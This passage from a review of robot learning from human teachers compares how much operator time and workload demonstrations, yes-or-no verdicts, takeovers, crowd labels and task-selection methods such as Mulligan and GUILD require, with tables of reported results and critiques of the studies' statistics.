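| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

People took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to give a yes-or-no verdict on the robot's motion. But they had to watch the whole motion before judging it, and with that time included, a demonstration took only 1.8 times as long as a verdict. A demonstration is therefore the better use of the person's time if it teaches the robot more than 1.8 times as much. It often will, because it provides a whole trajectory, while a "no" doesn't show which part of the motion was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest asking for a verdict after each part of the motion rather than at the end.

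People can also give verdicts on motions that they wouldn't demonstrate. Nobody had shown the robot Simon one of the directions it poured from, probably because its arm was hard to guide there.

The kinds of question differed less clearly in perceived effort than in time. Ten of the 18 people ranked verdicts as the easiest to answer, and three chose demonstrations. Seven ranked demonstrations as the hardest, and another seven chose feature questions, but these differences were not statistically significant. People answered feature questions quickly once they understood them, but the experimenter had to repeat them for several participants. Each kind of question was also used with only one skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills.

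In a separate experiment, 12 people learned simple tasks from videos and could ask the experimenter anything. On average, 82% of their questions were about features, and only 4% asked for a demonstration. But they could replay two recorded demonstrations as often as they liked, so they had little reason to ask for another.

A robot can also switch between kinds of request. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that estimates how much it would learn from a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two trajectories or a yes-or-no verdict, then picks the most informative. In four simulated tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than methods that used one kind of request or a fixed sequence. INQUIRE can also account for the teacher's physical or mental load, but the designer has to specify how much load each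 kind of request imposes. This is hard to determine because different measures of load can disagree.

### When measures of effort disagree

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured load in several ways at once. They analysed data from 144 people recruited online, half of whom taught a program to land a spacecraft in a simple game. Each person answered five requests of each kind:

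- Fly the spacecraft with the keyboard.
- Give a video of a landing attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
- Choose the better of two videos.
- Mark the best part of a video with a slider.

The other 72 people did the equivalent for image captions, for example by typing a caption or choosing between two.

After each kind of request, participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The researchers also timed the answers and gave participants a second task, pressing a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking up more attention.

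In the landing game, people rated marking the best part of a video as the hardest and most frustrating request, and it took them the longest. Demonstrating by flying did not feel significantly harder than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it took less time than comparing two videos. People preferred flying to any other request. But they reacted significantly more slowly to the circle when flying than when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so flying seems to have taken more attention than they noticed.

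With image captions, the measures disagreed even more. People again found marking the hardest, yet reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Someone studying a picture can look away more freely than someone flying a spacecraft. If their explanation is right, reaction time partly measures how urgent a task is, which matters if a demonstrator has to do something else at the same time.

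Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same category as marking the best part of a trajectory, but none of their participants corrected a trajectory. The study is therefore good evidence that short demonstrations can feel easy, but only indirect evidence that corrections feel hard.

Demonstrations are also more tiring when they involve moving a heavy robot arm instead of pressing keys. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people chose between options proposed by a robot and gave physical demand an average NASA-TLX score of 3.8. In an earlier study, 12 other people corrected a robot by guiding its arm, and their average was 31.7. The researchers found no evidence that choosing between options required more mental effort. The exact difference in physical demand is uncertain because the figures come from different studies, but a large one is to be expected.

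### When the robot asks

The timing of a question affects which kind of work the person has to do. *EgoAsk* (2026) studied this with household robots that learn about a person's belongings. In one condition, people decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In the other two, the robot asked questions, either after the task or during it.

When people led the teaching, they reported more effort checking for gaps in what the robot knew. They had the greatest need to recall the context when the robot asked its questions afterwards, and they rated questions along the way as the most interrupting. The finding about recalling context comes from a single survey question, because the three meant to measure it gave inconsistent answers.

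Demonstrators who label a recorded rollout can choose a convenient time, but they have to work out what was happening in it. Those who respond during the rollout have just seen what happened, but they have to be available while it runs.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught the robot Simon in three modes, in which it asked a question every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the person invited one. Looking back on their earlier work, Cakmak and Thomaz report that people disliked a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad. A learner designed to receive an answer to every query may therefore get fewer.

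### Requests that get harder step by step

A learner that always asks the most informative question may jump between unrelated situations. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing questions only for their value to the robot can make the teacher's job harder and reduce the quality of the teaching. They had 26 people teach a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and found that a hybrid strategy was a good compromise between the robot's learning and the workload people experienced.

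The same problem can arise with whole episodes. Suppose a robot requests ten episodes with starting positions chosen at random along a 30-centimetre line. Consecutive starts are 10 centimetres apart on average, so the nine moves between them add up to about 90 centimetres. If the same starts are sorted from one end to the other, the moves add up to at most 30 centimetres. The simple time model for switching doesn't capture this difference, because it assigns every switch the same amount of time.

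The method in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* limits the jumps in difficulty that demonstrators see by making requests in a fixed order. The requests come at regular intervals, and each starts about ten steps further back along the first demonstration, whether or not the learner has mastered the previous starting points.

This ordering limits how much the distance to the goal changes from one request to the next, but it doesn't limit changes in direction. In the cube-picking task, the cube could be at opposite ends of the widening arc around the goal in two consecutive requests.

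In simulation with recorded human demonstrations, the learner mastered a task with one obstacle in about 22,000 environment steps, compared with 70,000 for EARLY. In a task where the arm had to push a cube past an obstacle, the learner reached a 100% success rate, while EARLY reached about 40%.

The researchers then had 26 people teach the pushing task in simulation with a joystick. Half of them responded to requests from the new method, and half responded to EARLY. Everyone had to provide ten successful demonstrations. The table gives the medians:

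| | Requests in order of difficulty | EARLY |
|---|---|---|
| Human time (probably in minutes) | 2.35 | 5.95 |
| Failed attempts | 5 | 11 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 5 | 6 |
| Time pressure (NASA-TLX) | 5 | 15 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 3 | 7 |

The differences in human time and failed attempts were statistically significant, but none of the differences in workload were. The researchers suspect that the awkward joystick hid any effect of the order. With only 13 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference, especially in time pressure.

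Easier switching probably explains only part of the time saved. Many of the ordered requests start close to the goal, so the routes are shorter and offer fewer chances to hit the obstacle. The recorded time also runs from the start of training to the last successful demonstration, so it may include time spent waiting for requests. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers could have given another group the same starting positions in random order.

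The study also tested whether people learned to teach better. Participants chose ten starting positions themselves before and after responding to the robot's requests. The robot's final success rate rose by a median of 15 percentage points in the group with ordered requests and didn't change in the EARLY group. Seven of the 13 people with ordered requests said they had started to choose increasingly difficult positions.

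This comparison is unfair to EARLY because each group's demonstrations were used to train a different learning algorithm. Even after the guided phase, EARLY's median success rate was zero. EARLY may have been unable to learn the task from ten demonstrations, however well people chose them.

### Demonstrators who can't finish an episode

In that study, a typical participant failed in a third of all attempts with ordered requests, and in half with EARLY, while providing ten successful demonstrations. Anyone who requests a whole episode assumes that the demonstrator can complete one. Hou describes people who are expert at neither the task nor teaching as an open problem, and proposes choosing requests partly by what the person can demonstrate.

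Some people who struggle to demonstrate a whole task divide it up themselves. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had people teach a program to drive in a racing game. Of the 34 participants they analysed, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Participants could place the car anywhere on the track and set its direction and speed. Some used this to demonstrate separate segments because they couldn't reliably complete the circuit. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many did so, or whether it led to better policies.

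An invented example shows when segments save effort. A lap has ten corners, and a mistake at any corner means starting the demonstration again. The driver needs either one clean lap or one clean recording of each corner:

| Chance of taking a corner cleanly | Method | Corners attempted, on average | Starts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Whole lap | 18.7 | 2.9 |
| 90% | Separate corners | 11.1 | 11.1 |
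| 70% | Whole lap | 114.7 | 35.4 |
| 70% | Separate corners | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Doing the corners separately saves the better driver about eight corners of driving but requires about eight more starts, so it saves time only if setting up a start is quicker than driving a corner. It saves the weaker driver a great deal of driving and many starts.

Segments omit some of what a complete lap would show. The driver chooses the car's speed and position at the start of each segment, so the recordings may not show how to enter a corner after taking the previous one badly. For a learner like EARLY, which receives its main reward at the goal, a segment that ends before the goal would also contain no example of success.

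InterPReT lets people give written instructions as well as demonstrations. A language model turns instructions such as "slow down before turns" into the structure of a policy, and the demonstrations determine the policy's numerical settings. People who could give instructions recorded 5,455 steps on average, compared with 9,699 for people who could only demonstrate. (The paper labels these figures as demonstrations, but they only make sense as steps.) The two groups' policies drove equally well on the training track, but those trained with instructions drove better on new tracks.

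People recorded almost 50% fewer steps with instructions than without, but they didn't finish any sooner. They took about 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the game's 25 steps per second, the recorded driving took only about 3.6 of those minutes with instructions and 6.5 without. People also had to test the policy and decide what to teach next. The two groups rated the system equally usable.

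### Takeovers that leave the person less to do

With takeovers, the person does not have to operate the robot during the parts of an episode it can handle alone. But the burden also includes watching for when to step in and switching in and out of control, and a method can reduce the operating effort without reducing either.

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the operating effort. The person demonstrates the task once and marks the stages where the robot is near or touching an object. A program then adapts this demonstration to new object positions and acts as an assistant demonstrator. It records the remaining initial episodes and, once the learner is acting, takes over from it part of the time. The person intervenes only when the task is about to fail.

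The researchers compared Easy-IIL with HG-DAgger (the method of Kelly and colleagues), IWR and Sirius, three methods in which a person records all the initial episodes and makes all the corrections. With Easy-IIL, the person performed a share of the actions nine to ten times smaller than with the other methods, and the average success rates of the trained policies differed by less than four percentage points.

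Ten people taught two simulated tasks, and five of them also taught two tasks on a real robot. They rated their workload with Raw-TLX, the unweighted average of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 0 to 100. The comparison uses whichever of the three other methods had the lowest total workload:

| Task | Participants | Other method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a basketball in a hoop (simulated) | 10 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
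| Putting chicken in a saucepan (simulated) | 10 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hanging up a cup (real) | 5 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Putting a toy duck in a cooker (real) | 5 | 81.7 | 38.3 |

People operated the robot around 90% less, but their perceived workload fell by only about half. Workload scores aren't exactly proportional to effort, but watching the robot may account for much of the remaining workload. In simulation, the assistant succeeded on its own about 90% of the time, so the person had to stay alert through many successful attempts to catch a few failures. Zhang and colleagues say their method complements systems that detect when a robot needs help, which address this need to stay alert. The researchers report only combined workload scores, so it isn't clear whether mental demand fell as much as physical demand.

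The paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for the reduction in workload. With one rating from each of five people, its test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.06, so the reported value can't apply to each of the real tasks separately unless the test included several ratings per person. The reduction is still large and similar in all four tasks.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, let the robot's policy help during the takeover. The robot carries out a weighted average of the person's command and the policy's command:

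action = (1 − α) × person's command + α × policy's command

If α is 0.5 and the person commands a speed of 1.0 while the policy commands 0.6, the robot moves at 0.8. The system lowers α, giving the person more control, when the two commands point in different directions, when the policy is in an unfamiliar state or when the person pushes the controller harder.

The analysis covered 14 people with little robotics experience. Each taught a real robot either to put a can in a cupboard or to scoop almonds into a bag. They completed ten attempts with BlenDAgger and ten with HG-DAgger, which gives the person full control during a takeover. The order of the methods varied between participants.

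Smith and colleagues report *Bayes factors*, which compare how likely the data would be with and without a difference between the methods. They treat values above 3 as evidence for a difference, values below one third as evidence against it, and values in between as inconclusive. With BlenDAgger, successful attempts took less time (Bayes factor 13.3) and people were in control for fewer steps (Bayes factor 20.5). The result for workload, measured with a weighted version of NASA-TLX, was inconclusive (Bayes factor 0.54), so it is unclear whether teaching felt easier.

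People using BlenDAgger still have to watch every attempt and decide when to step in, but each change of control is less abrupt. The robot's movements changed 57% less sharply at the start and end of a takeover, though there was evidence against a difference in how smooth people thought the robot was (0.26).

Neither study reports how many times control changed hands, so neither shows whether people had to switch less often. Hoque and colleagues did count switches and found that LazyDAgger needed up to 79% fewer than SafeDAgger.

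## Data collection on physical robots

Somebody has to put the objects back in place before each episode on a physical robot, and somebody usually has to watch while the robot moves. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a session in which a robot arm pressed a rope into two clips. The 200 episodes took 5.2 hours but contained only 104 minutes of recorded motion. Each episode averaged 31 seconds of motion and 62 seconds of scene resets and other pauses.

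### What an episode costs

Set-up time affects some requests much more than others. In the cable task, a typical whole demonstration lasted 18.6 seconds. During supervised rollouts, the operator controlled the arm 32% to 44% of the time, depending on the round. The table below uses 40% and the robot's rate of 15 actions per second. It also assumes that the operator stays with the robot throughout, every episode needs 62 seconds of set-up, and a label takes 10 seconds.

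| What the operator provides | Operator's time | Labelled steps | Cost per step, relative to a whole demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole demonstration | 81 seconds | 279 | 1 |
| Takeovers during one rollout | 94 seconds | 187 | 1.7 |
| 50 labels after one rollout | 594 seconds | 50 | 41 |
| One label after one rollout | 104 seconds | 1 | 360 |

With takeovers, the operator controls the arm for 12 seconds per episode instead of 19, but spends more time on the episode overall. Collecting one label per rollout, as in STAGGER, is extremely inefficient on a physical robot because every label requires a new rollout and reset. Labelling 50 states per rollout yields 50 labels for each reset, and labelling existing recordings requires no new resets.

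Corrections also require equipment and time to retrain the policy. Ai and colleagues estimate that the parts for their takeover handles cost about $1,090 for a single robot arm and $2,500 for a two-armed robot, excluding the robot. For the two-armed robot, they also retrained a large pretrained policy after every round of corrections, which took about seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

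### Takeovers and the time between them

If takeovers don't save the operator time, they are worthwhile only if the learner improves more per episode. Ai and colleagues tested this by starting with the same data and adding either 100 whole demonstrations or 100 supervised rollouts with corrections. Across eight tasks, six of them on physical robots, average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with the demonstrations and to 93.9% with the corrections.

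The corrections came in four rounds with retraining in between, which could have explained the difference. Two simulated tasks show that it explains only a small part:

| Additional data | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio | Putting strawberries in a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations | 30.4% | 55.6% |
| 100 corrected rollouts in one batch | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| 100 corrected rollouts in four rounds | 90.0% | 92.8% |

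In these two tasks, a person decided when to intervene, but a program made the corrective movements, so clumsy human corrections couldn't affect the results.

Over the four rounds, the average time under human control per episode fell by 72% across the eight tasks. This reduces the work at the controls, but it also makes supervision less productive, because an episode without a takeover adds no training data in this scheme and still needs the same reset and attention as any other.

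A smaller study looked at whether human control also declines with different operators. Three people with varying experience of remote control taught a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack, each supervising 25 episodes in each of three rounds. The published figures are cumulative, so the final share still includes the first round. If every round contained the same amount of robot motion, the share for the later rounds alone would be lower:

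| Share of time under human control | Round 1 | All three rounds | Rounds 2 and 3 alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 16.1% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| Second operator | 34.6% | 19.9% | 12.6% |
| Third operator | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

The share fell for all three operators, so the decline doesn't depend on one unusually skilled person. But three people are too few to estimate how large the decline would be for a typical operator, or how it depends on experience. Even if the share were as likely to rise as to fall, it would fall for all three one time in eight. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of an improving policy from that of operators correcting faster with practice or starting to let more mistakes pass.

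The time saved is also small. A mug-hanging episode lasts about 23 seconds, so even the second operator, whose share fell the most, went from controlling the robot for about 8 seconds per episode to about 3. Ai and colleagues didn't measure total operator time, which also includes time spent watching between takeovers. Between 40% and 55% of each operator's 75 episodes needed no takeover, so each operator supervised at least 30 episodes that produced no new training data.

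### Starting where the policy failed

Starting supervised episodes where the policy is likely to need help can make them more productive. Ankile and colleagues ran a simulated policy 50 times from each of 80 starting positions. It succeeded 86% of the time, and the hardest 20 starts accounted for 95% of the failures. The policy therefore failed in about 53% of attempts from those 20 starts and about 1% from the other 60. If an operator spread episodes evenly across all the starts, three quarters of the episodes would begin where there is almost nothing to correct.

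Their method, Mulligan, chooses the starts as follows:

1. The operator records 100 demonstrations from evenly spaced starts, and the learner trains on them.
2. The policy attempts 50 test episodes from new starts without help.
3. The next round has 50 supervised episodes. Up to 25 of them repeat starts from which the policy has just failed, beginning with those where it failed earliest in the task.
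4. The remaining episodes fill gaps. Each begins at the possible start farthest from all the starts collected or chosen so far.
5. The operator takes over when the policy goes wrong. If the correction shows only how to repair a mistake, such as picking up a dropped object, the operator resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same start. This demonstration replaces one of the gap-filling episodes.
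6. The learner retrains on all the human actions from successful episodes, and the process returns to step 2.

Suppose the possible starting points lie on a line from 0 to 10. Earlier episodes began at 1, 4 and 9, and the policy has just failed from 2. The next round starts one episode from 2 again, and its first gap-filling episode starts at 6.5, which is 2.5 from the nearest earlier starting points, 4 and 9.

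Unlike EARLY, which can overlook a crash that the learner has come to expect, Mulligan responds to the failure itself.

Ankile and colleagues tested Mulligan on the cable task and two others: inserting a pen into a holder with about a millimetre to spare, and placing a nut on a peg. The objects could start anywhere in areas tens of centimetres wide. They compared Mulligan with HG-DAgger, the takeover method of Kelly and colleagues, which was run from randomly chosen starts for the same number of episodes. Operators didn't know which method an episode belonged to.

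The full system also includes a value function, trained on all the recorded episodes, including failures. The policy proposes up to 32 short sequences of actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives the success rates after the final round, from 50 test episodes per policy:

| Task | HG-DAgger, random starts | Mulligan's data, no value function | Mulligan's data and value function |
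|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Nut | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Cable | 18% | 28% | 34% |

The full system therefore gained 34, 10 and 16 percentage points. Of these, 22, 8 and 10 points came from the way the data were collected, and 12, 2 and 6 from the value function. None of the value function's gains was statistically significant on its own. Pooling the test episodes from all rounds gives a steadier estimate of the gain from data collection: 11.7 points for the pen, 10.9 for the nut and 6.0 for the cable, all statistically significant. But each strategy had only one collection campaign per task, and each policy only one training run, so these tests don't account for chance variation in collection or training.

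The smaller gain on the cable task makes sense. The policies there failed from at least about two thirds of the test starts in every round, so the failures were not confined to a small area to return to.

Even the gain from better data isn't entirely due to revisiting failures, because Mulligan also spaces its starts evenly and adds whole demonstrations. Ankile and colleagues separated these effects in one round of a simulated nut task, using a value function throughout:

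| How the round's data were collected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random starts | 85.7% |
| Evenly spaced starts | 89.6% |
| Starts chosen from failures and gaps | 92.7% |
| The same, with whole demonstrations after some failures | 93.5% |

Evenly spaced starts produced about half of the total gain and can be chosen without information about the learner, so they would be a stricter comparison for EARLY than random starts.

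On the physical robot, the additional whole demonstrations helped most in the early rounds. After the first round of the pen task, the success rate was 38% with the additional demonstrations and 14% with takeovers alone, for the same number of episodes. After the second round, the rates were 47% and 48%. The nut task followed a similar pattern, with success rates of 34% and 28% after the first round, 54% and 40% after the second, and little difference later. Whole demonstrations seem to help a policy that can't yet do the task, while a more capable policy seems to learn as much from takeovers.

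Ankile and colleagues report the gain per supervised episode but not per operator hour, because they timed only one session. Both strategies used the same number of teaching episodes, and Mulligan's episodes contained 4% to 7% less recorded motion, so the teaching itself probably took about the same time under both.

But Mulligan needs test episodes to find the failures. If set-up takes as long as in the cable session, the 350 teaching episodes for the pen task would take about 7.6 hours, and the 250 test episodes that guide them would take another 6.1 hours. An operator using random starts could spend those 6.1 hours on more teaching, but the study doesn't test whether the extra teaching would close the gap.

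The extra cost would be lower if the robot were already doing useful work under supervision, since its failures would provide the same information. The teaching episodes can also be useful work, since 98% of them ended with the task completed under either strategy when an operator was ready to step in.

### Choosing which task to demonstrate

Mulligan requires the operator to set up the situations in which the robot will later work. This may be impossible for a robot that will work in somebody's home but has to learn in a laboratory kitchen. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The operator gives only whole demonstrations, and the method selects which task to demonstrate next.

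A model that processes images and text first proposes tasks that resemble the target task and are possible in the available rooms. The operator demonstrates each of them a few times, and the learner trains on the results. The method then estimates how much each demonstration helped, using a few recorded demonstrations of the target task as a test. For demonstration k, it calculates

Iₖ = −∂L/∂wₖ

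Here L is the learner's prediction error on the target demonstrations, and wₖ is the weight of demonstration k in training. A positive score means that increasing the demonstration's weight slightly would reduce the error. The method computes all the scores by tracing the effect of each weight back through a single training run, so it doesn't have to remove each demonstration in turn and retrain the learner.

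The operator then records a batch of demonstrations for the task with the highest average score. Suppose three demonstrations of one task score 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03, and three of another score 0.09, −0.06 and 0.00. The averages are 0.03 and 0.01, so the operator continues with the first task, even though the best single demonstration came from the second. After each batch, the learner retrains and the method recalculates the scores, because a task becomes less useful once the data cover it well. The model also proposes new tasks from time to time.

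Dass and colleagues tested GUILD on four target tasks in six mock-ups of kitchens, bathrooms and offices. Policies trained with GUILD succeeded about 25% more often on average than policies trained on demonstrations spread evenly over the proposed tasks. They also did better on average than policies trained on data planned by two roboticists with four to five years of experience. In a separate test, policies trained on data GUILD selected from an existing pool of 49 tasks did better than policies trained on the whole pool, which included data from the target room. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so individual success rates have a sampling error of about 10 percentage points.

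In simulation, eight roboticists planned data collection for three tasks. On average, their plans worked about as well as spreading demonstrations evenly over the model's proposals, and less well than GUILD. Some of the roboticists did beat GUILD on individual tasks.

The scores are not always reliable. Across datasets collected in different ways, the rank correlation between the average score and the policy's success was 0.75 and 0.78 in two simulated tasks, but −0.23 in the third, where success rates varied little. The scores also measure how well the learner predicts the demonstrator's actions in recorded states, so, as with behaviour cloning, they provide little information about what happens after a mistake. Mulligan captures such failures directly, but it requires running the policy in the situations that matter.

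Recording a whole batch for one task is convenient on a physical robot, because the operator can keep the same room and objects for six demonstrations in a row. Picking tasks at random, with higher-scoring tasks more likely to be picked, worked about as well in simulation but would require changing the scene more often. For three of the four targets, the published settings imply 192 demonstrations, of which 72 were initial trials to find out whether newly proposed tasks were useful. Dass and colleagues don't report operator hours or how long people waited for the 20 rounds of retraining and scoring.

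### Labels from people without a robot

A robot can carry out only one action from each state it visits, but people can suggest other actions afterwards from a recording. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) collects these suggestions as labels without occupying a robot. An expert first records complete runs of a task. A website then shows remote annotators a 3D reconstruction of each decision point, such as the moment before the robot reaches for a cube, and they drag a virtual gripper to where it should go next.

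The answer specifies the gripper's position and angle and whether it should be open or closed. Software works out how to move the gripper there, so one answer covers a whole movement rather than a single instant of control.

The 47 annotators were mostly students, and 37 of them had never used a robot arm. They typically took between 7 and 12 seconds per answer, depending on the task. A researcher checked every answer and accepted between 51% and 98%:

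| Task | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 51% |
| Pouring nails from a cup | 66% |
| Sorting cubes by colour | 83% |
| Pressing light switches | 94% |
| Inserting a rod into a hole | 98% |

The researcher rejected some workable actions because they didn't fit the strategy in the recorded runs. At 10 seconds per answer and 66% acceptance, each accepted label takes about 15 seconds of annotator time, plus the researcher's time to check it.

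Song and colleagues compared these labels with further expert demonstrations on a physical robot. They trained policies on a base set of demonstrations and various additions, and tested each policy 25 times per task. The averages below cover the five tasks, with the switch task scored by the share of lights turned on:

| Data added to the base demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
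| More expert demonstrations | 53.2% |
| Recorded runs with one action per decision point | 40.2% |
| The same runs with two actions | 54.6% |
| The same runs with five actions | 61.6% |
| The same runs with ten actions | 73.2% |

Going from one action to ten per decision point raised the success rate by 33 percentage points without more robot time. The additional expert demonstrations took about as much robot time as the annotated runs (2.3 hours compared with 2.2) but led to a lower success rate than ten actions per decision point.

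The annotated data needed about 1.5 times as much human time as the expert demonstrations to reach the same success rate, and collecting ten actions per decision point takes far longer. In the sorting task, each of the 50 runs has eight decision points that annotators could label. Nine additional actions per decision point would make 3,600 accepted labels, which would take about 12 hours at 10 seconds per answer and 83% acceptance. But divided among 47 people, who can all work at once, that is only about 15 minutes each.

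In a second experiment, the policies predicted the gripper's next target directly, without any added expert demonstrations. Ten actions per decision point raised average success from 38.7% to 74.2%. When the researchers replaced the annotators' answers with random variations on the recorded action, success was 43.3%, so having more labels does not by itself explain the improvement.

Additional labels for the same state have a built-in limit. Song and colleagues split the random variation in the training signal into two parts:

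variance = A/K + S

A is the variance from the choice among valid actions, S is the variance from which states the recordings happen to contain, and K is the number of independent labels per state. If A and S are both 1, ten labels per state reduce the total variance from 2 to 1.1. Twice as many independently recorded states, with one label each, would halve both parts and reduce the total to 1. More labels should therefore help most where many different actions are valid. In the second experiment, the gain was 22 points for inserting the rod, where only one action was right, and 46 for pressing a switch, where several were often valid.

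The labels supplement whole demonstrations but can't replace them, because they add no new states. Nobody carries out the suggested actions during data collection, so a policy that follows one may reach a state that the data don't cover. Song and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting only actions that fit the recorded strategy and giving each suggestion less weight in training than the action the robot carried out. They propose repeated rounds of DAgger-style annotation as future work. Annotators could then also label the states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes, but collecting those states would again require a robot and somebody to reset the scene.
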